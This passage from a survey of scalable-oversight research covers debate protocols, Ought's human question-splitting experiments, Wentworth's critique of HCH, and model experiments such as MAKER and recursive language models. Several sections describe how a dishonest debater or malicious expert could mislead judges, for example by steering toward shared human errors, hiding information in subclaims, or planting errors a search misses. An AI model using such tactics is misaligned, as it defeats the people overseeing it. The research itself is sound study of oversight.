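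Stability matters because a dishonest Bob can copy the honest Bob's response to RSA-2048. Suppose Alice gives a correct argument with ten necessary subclaims. Bob says the conclusion is false, then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, and each is off by only 0.1. If every subclaim splits the same way, the error shrinks to 0.01 and then to 0.001. The protocol can't distinguish this case from a false argument with a hidden flaw, so it accepts neither. Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because a false argument still loses.

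The value of ρ also determines how many debates training requires. In ordinary recursive debate with d levels, an opponent who picks branches at random needs about q^d debates to catch one flaw. The new protocol needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful training signal. Suppose every claim rests on a majority vote among three true subclaims, so that q is 3 and ρ is 1.5. With 20 levels, the number of debates falls from 3.5 billion to about 3,300, ignoring constants. In Christiano's tree for 100-bit primes, q and ρ are both 2, so the new protocol does not reduce the number.

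The number of subclaims, q, also has to stay small. Bob gives probabilities for all 2^q combinations, and the limit on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The main theorem in the original preprint had an error because the preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became coauthors of the corrected version of July 2026. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use this kind of debate only for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Whether most important questions have stable arguments is an open problem.

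### Less reading, or only one debater

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a circuit of about a million gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the 20-bit number of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, 23 bits in all. More generally, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, can settle any problem that efficient debate can decide. But the result does not address obfuscation, because the debaters in this model are all-powerful and Bob always finds the faulty gate.

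Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. They design proofs in which a single untrusted system convinces the judge. These work if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. The judge can then check a sample instead of every answer. One version, which is secure against any cheat with realistic computing power, needs on the order of 1/ε human answers, or about 100 when ε is 1%.

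Arguments still need to tolerate errors when there is only one debater. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method works for every computation that uses human answers. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

All these protocols end with a human judging something simple, and people can be wrong about simple things. If the judge believes that 1 is prime, a dishonest Bob can defeat a correct count of the primes below 32 by leading the debate down to whether 1 is prime.

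Debate makes such mistakes more dangerous because a debater can steer towards them. If one simple question in a million misled every judge, a random check would almost never find one. A tree with 2^100 questions at the bottom would contain about 10^24 misleading ones, and a dishonest debater would need only one that supported a false answer at the root.

The theorems on debate don't prevent this, because they define the correct answer through human judgement. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate could still work if the judge gave wrong answers to a limited set of questions. The corrected paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human error as unsolved, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

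An argument that survives changes to 1% of the human answers also survives a shared error in fewer than 1% of them. Chen and colleagues suggest making conclusions more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people, but shared errors tend to affect whole groups of questions. In the caffeine review, judges who don't recognize a certain statistical flaw will miss it in every study that has it, however many judges there are. Developers could try to predict and correct for such mistakes, but they would need another source of correct answers to learn from.

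## Experiments with people and with models as the nodes

The theorems about trees and debates assume that someone can split a hard question into easier ones. Ought (2018) began to test whether people could do this, using them in place of the language models that might later do it.

### Ten minutes with somebody else's notes

In a game called Relay, each player worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, wrote notes for the next player and left. The players shared a document and could write and run code. They worked one after another rather than in a tree, and could divide the problem however they liked.

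The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually take a short program to solve. One puzzle suggested for the game is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of its digits are cubes. The programmer who suggested it was 75% confident of solving it alone in five hours. Thirty players would also have five hours in total.

In total, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, four of which they solved. The average puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work, and 15 of the 40 received 40 minutes at most. The failures are also hard to attribute to the splitting, because some of the players could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

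Before anyone played, one researcher predicted that the cube puzzle would take more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, or over 250 hours and about 1,500 players, unless somebody could solve the whole puzzle in one turn. The prediction fits one player's report that players spent most of their turn catching up on the notes and often repeated earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone.

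Ought found that players needed several turns to learn to help the next person instead of getting as far as they could themselves. They were also mostly strangers, who could not be sure that earlier players' code was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. Relay is decent evidence that unpractised strangers do badly at this kind of work, but weak evidence about a practised team and weaker still about copies of one person.

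### Ninety seconds per question

Ought's other trials that year did use trees. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people from AI research organizations mostly worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each person saw one node at a time, usually for 90 seconds, and decided what to ask next.

Groups needed at least one to two hours for a question that takes one person five to ten minutes, so they finished only a few. Ought was confident that groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and judged the method "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It warned that the sessions were exploratory and had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much they could read and write, for example to 400 characters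 per node.

To save time, Ought introduced *oracles*, people who know all the background and have no time limit. They answer the subquestions that a group could clearly work out for itself and leave the doubtful ones to the group. Like the predictor in HCHᴾ, an oracle replaces a whole subtree with one answer. The result then depends on whether the organizers are right about which subtrees a group could have handled.

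A machine can take over much more of the work when every step follows an exact rule. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used question-answering software to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The software stored each of his steps and reused it whenever the same situation came up. After he worked through two short expressions, it could evaluate every other expression in the language without him. Stored steps would help much less with reading comprehension, which has no such rules.

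### One honest expert and one malicious expert

In 2019, Ought switched from having people build answers out of subquestions to having them judge answers that experts had already written. The trees for producing answers to interesting questions had grown far too large, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the new trials, which pitted a malicious expert against an honest one. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review, but both experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other gave a wrong answer designed to sound plausible.

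The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge followed the same procedure to decide which answer was honest. The process ended when judges chose without asking more questions. The rules stopped either expert from lying about a quotation or its position in the review, so every dispute could in principle be settled by the text.

Here the judges chose the subquestions, some steps could be checked exactly, and one of the two answerers was hostile. The setting resembles that of the recursive search, but the search follows a single path and consults a human only at the end. In Ought's version, every question started another contest with another judge. If each judge used all six questions, three levels would contain 258 questions in total.

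One tree ran for more than two months and went through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people without producing an answer at the root. Ought then tried a version closer to debate, in which the two experts agreed to explore one branch and accepted each other's answers everywhere else.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. It had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many of the strategies that emerged worked only for album reviews or for the game's particular rules. A more general idea was to ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between them and follow it. But the malicious expert can recommend a bad procedure, so another judge has to choose between two procedures instead of two answers.

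Even skilled participants misread questions and lost by accident. Ought planned to give the same task to several people and let them vote.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Another of the 2019 ideas was to have an expert write a complete argument, and then to check it piece by piece. Ought (2020) tested this on Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

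Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument. Some saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if they were all true. Others saw the quotations for one subclaim and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The full arguments had 4.2 steps on average, with about 7.5 judgements per step. An expert who argued for a false claim was trying to mislead, so these trials also had an adversary, though one who had to commit to the whole argument in advance.

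The outcome depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judgements. The 1st percentile in the table is practically the lowest estimate any judge gave.

| A step passes if | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 1st percentile is above 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| the 25th percentile is above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| the median is above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

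Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The result in the first row is much better, but the researchers picked its settings after seeing the data, so it probably overstates how well the method would do on new reviews. With the simpler arguments, which had one step and no subclaims, the best settings classified 65% of claims correctly. The difference between that and the first row is too small to establish that splitting the argument further helped.

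Requiring every step to pass rejects many true claims. If steps failed independently, a 42% acceptance rate for true claims, at 4.2 steps per claim, would mean that a sound step passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a sound 20-step argument would pass only about 2% of the time.

However, the judges' errors were not independent. They tended to believe whatever claim they saw, and their average probability estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. A majority vote is a poor way to correct a shared bias. The most successful setting in effect let one sceptical judge reject a step, which catches more false claims but also rejects many true ones.

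With the settings in the second row, nine false claims got through. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Nothing showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the actual reason was the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, so had no way to point out that evidence was missing.

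The same settings rejected 12 true claims. In six cases, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, a reviewer might convey that a film is good by describing its scenes for a paragraph, without saying so in any one sentence. This is a small version of Wei Dai's worry about translators who see only fragments, since each judge can be right about a fragment and still miss what the passage means.

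Ought proposed letting the second expert explain objections in words, making each step simpler, and building deeper trees, but it had not tested these changes. In 2022, Ought looked back on its early work and said that failures had been hard to interpret because it could not tell whether the method was at fault or the task was a poor test of it.

By then it was building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. To find out whether a study was double-blind, for example, Elicit could check whether the participants were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether one particular paragraph mentions a placebo. It can highlight the relevant phrases so that a reader can check the answer quickly. This avoids the difficulty that many of the judges could not overcome, because the small questions are easy and the way to divide the main question is already known.

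### If organizations cannot do it

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the outcome of Ought's trials was predictable. He argued that companies and governments already divide hard problems among many people and often fail, despite strong financial reasons to do it well. In a deliberately one-sided essay, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and asked why anyone would expect it to do better.

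His explanation is that most problems are hard to split well, because a split works only if the people on either side need to tell each other very little. Suppose a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from one person who knew both. People have faced this problem for centuries without finding a general solution.

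An engineer who agreed with him described teams of about ten people designing complex devices. The team members had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. The engineer expected a project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

Wei Dai replied that economists usually attribute organizations' inefficiencies to their members' conflicting interests. Copies of one person would not have these conflicts. Wentworth answered that most people in real bureaucracies already mean well, and that the harder problem is getting information to whoever needs it.

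Another participant supported him with an example from a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other, but they spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risks until they replaced the rules with a charge of one dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The charge saved time even though nobody had been cheating, because everyone then knew how much a risk cost the others.

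Dai did not think this settled the matter, since HCH has unlimited labour and can spend hours on explanations. Wentworth answered that more labour cannot supply judgement that the person at the top lacks. Somebody who cannot tell a real expert from a convincing fraud probably also cannot tell who would give good advice on the question. Asking another copy does not help, because the copy cannot tell either.

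This is a strong argument against delegating every hard judgement, but it doesn't show that such judgements are common. One defender of HCH suggested that the person at the top could pass the whole question to something like a scientific community, with competing teams that criticize each other's work. HCH could devote over 99% of its effort to checking, which no company could sustain. Wentworth replied that the person would still need to know how to organize all that checking.

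Wentworth was most persuaded by the reply that if one AI model fills every position, its developers can design an elaborate procedure once and use it everywhere, whereas every new employee in a company has to learn how to work with the others. He accepted that this was a real advantage and said that testing such procedures on people should be a high priority. He was less impressed by the suggestion that a tree of 2^100 agents might succeed where a company of 1,000 people fails, because organizations usually work worse as they grow.

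Neither side denies that some problems split well, as assembly lines show. Wentworth was more hopeful about splitting problems in mathematics than problems that involve the physical world. He claimed that alignment research consists of many subproblems, and that the whole approach could fail if nobody can split one of them. He also complained that some published studies had got reasonable results by choosing easily split tasks and programming the split in advance. The early experiments with models are open to this criticism.

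### Models that learn from a supplied split

Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on algorithmic tasks in 2018. A program replaced the human and supplied the subquestions, and the model learned from the combined answers without an outside score. The model learned complex behaviour efficiently, which shows that a model can replace the lower levels of a tree when the questions are split correctly. The experiments included no hostile predictor and did not test whether people would find good splits for less tidy questions.

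In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to break questions into parts on its own. To answer where the river that rises in Shannon Pot ends, for example, the system first has to ask which river that is, then where it ends. It searched Google for the answer to each part and got about 30% of the full questions right.

For questions that call for a numerical estimate, GPT-2 learned from splits that people had written. To estimate the number of cells in a tiny frog, for example, one person divided the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. On questions held back from training, GPT-2 produced the same split as the person 15% of the time. A different split can work equally well, such as dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a cell. But the recursive search refutes a predictor whenever its predicted step differs from the human's, so it would refute GPT-2 at most nodes, including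 those where GPT-2's split was sensible.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues used the idea to summarize whole books. A fixed program cut each book into sections, a version of GPT-3 summarized the sections, and the model then summarized groups of summaries until only one remained. A person could compare each summary with the text it came from without reading the whole book. The final summaries were usually sensible, but only about one in 20 matched a human-written summary in quality.

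Checking a summary in this way does not reveal what earlier summaries left out. If the model leaves a murder out of the summary of chapter 3, every later summary can omit the murder and still be faithful to the text it summarizes. Only someone who goes back to chapter 3 can find the mistake. A detail that looks trivial in chapter 3 may also turn out to matter in chapter 30, so leaving it out may have been reasonable when the model wrote the summary.

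### A million moves without a mistake

MAKER, a system from 2025, took splitting to an extreme by using a separate call to a language model for each move of the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. MAKER completed the 20-disc version, which takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

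It did so by voting at every step. The system kept asking for the next move until one candidate was ahead of every other by k votes. Suppose that each call is independent, has two possible answers and is right with probability p. The wrong answer then wins with probability

(1 − p)^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k].

If each call is wrong 0.2% of the time, a run without voting would contain about 2,100 errors. The table shows how quickly requiring a lead in the vote reduces that number.

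| Required lead (k) | Chance that a vote picks the wrong move | Expected errors in the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 2,100 |
| 2 | 0.0004% | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.0000008% | 0.008 |

Each additional vote in the lead makes errors about 500 times rarer, so even a much longer task would need only a slightly larger lead. This is a good reason to think that long chains of model calls don't have to fail from accumulated errors.

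It is a much weaker answer to Wentworth, because the researchers chose how to split the task and told the model the rule for finding the next move. No call had to work out how to solve the puzzle, whereas the players in Relay had to work out how to solve theirs. Each move also had one correct answer in a fixed format, so a program could count the votes, which it could not do with written plans.

Voting also fails at any position where the model is usually wrong, and one such position among a million would probably ruin the run. The run's success suggests that the puzzle had no such position for this model, but nobody was trying to create one, and an adversarial predictor would need only one.

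### Models that choose their own subquestions

The *recursive language models* of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) handle inputs too long for a model to read at once. The input stays in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search it, open parts of it and call a language model on those parts. This resembles the use of pointers in strong HCH.

The model itself decides how to split the task, which avoids one of Wentworth's complaints. The approach worked on inputs up to about 100 times as long as the underlying model could read directly. But the main experiments used only one level of calls, a very shallow tree, and finding or counting things in a long text is easier to divide up than designing a laser.

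Letting the model choose the split can also make errors occur together. Suppose the model counts the complaints among 1,000 customer messages, using a separate call for each message. If each call has an independent 1% chance of error, there will be about ten mistakes, and some will cancel. But if the instruction doesn't specify whether a polite request for a refund counts as a complaint, every call may make the same choice, and the total could be wrong by hundreds. Repeating the calls would not reveal the problem, because they would all receive the same unclear instruction. The recursive search would also miss it if both predictors misread the instruction in the same way.

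None of these experiments ran the search between predictors of a person, one of which was hostile. Ought's album reviews came closest, but the experts there argued for their answers instead of predicting what a particular human would say. A direct test would need a person whose answers to a whole tree of questions are on record, a model trained to predict those answers well, and a second model trained to match the first except for a few planted errors that change the root answer. Researchers could then count how often the search found a planted error, how often it wrongly rejected the good model, and how many questions the person had to answer.
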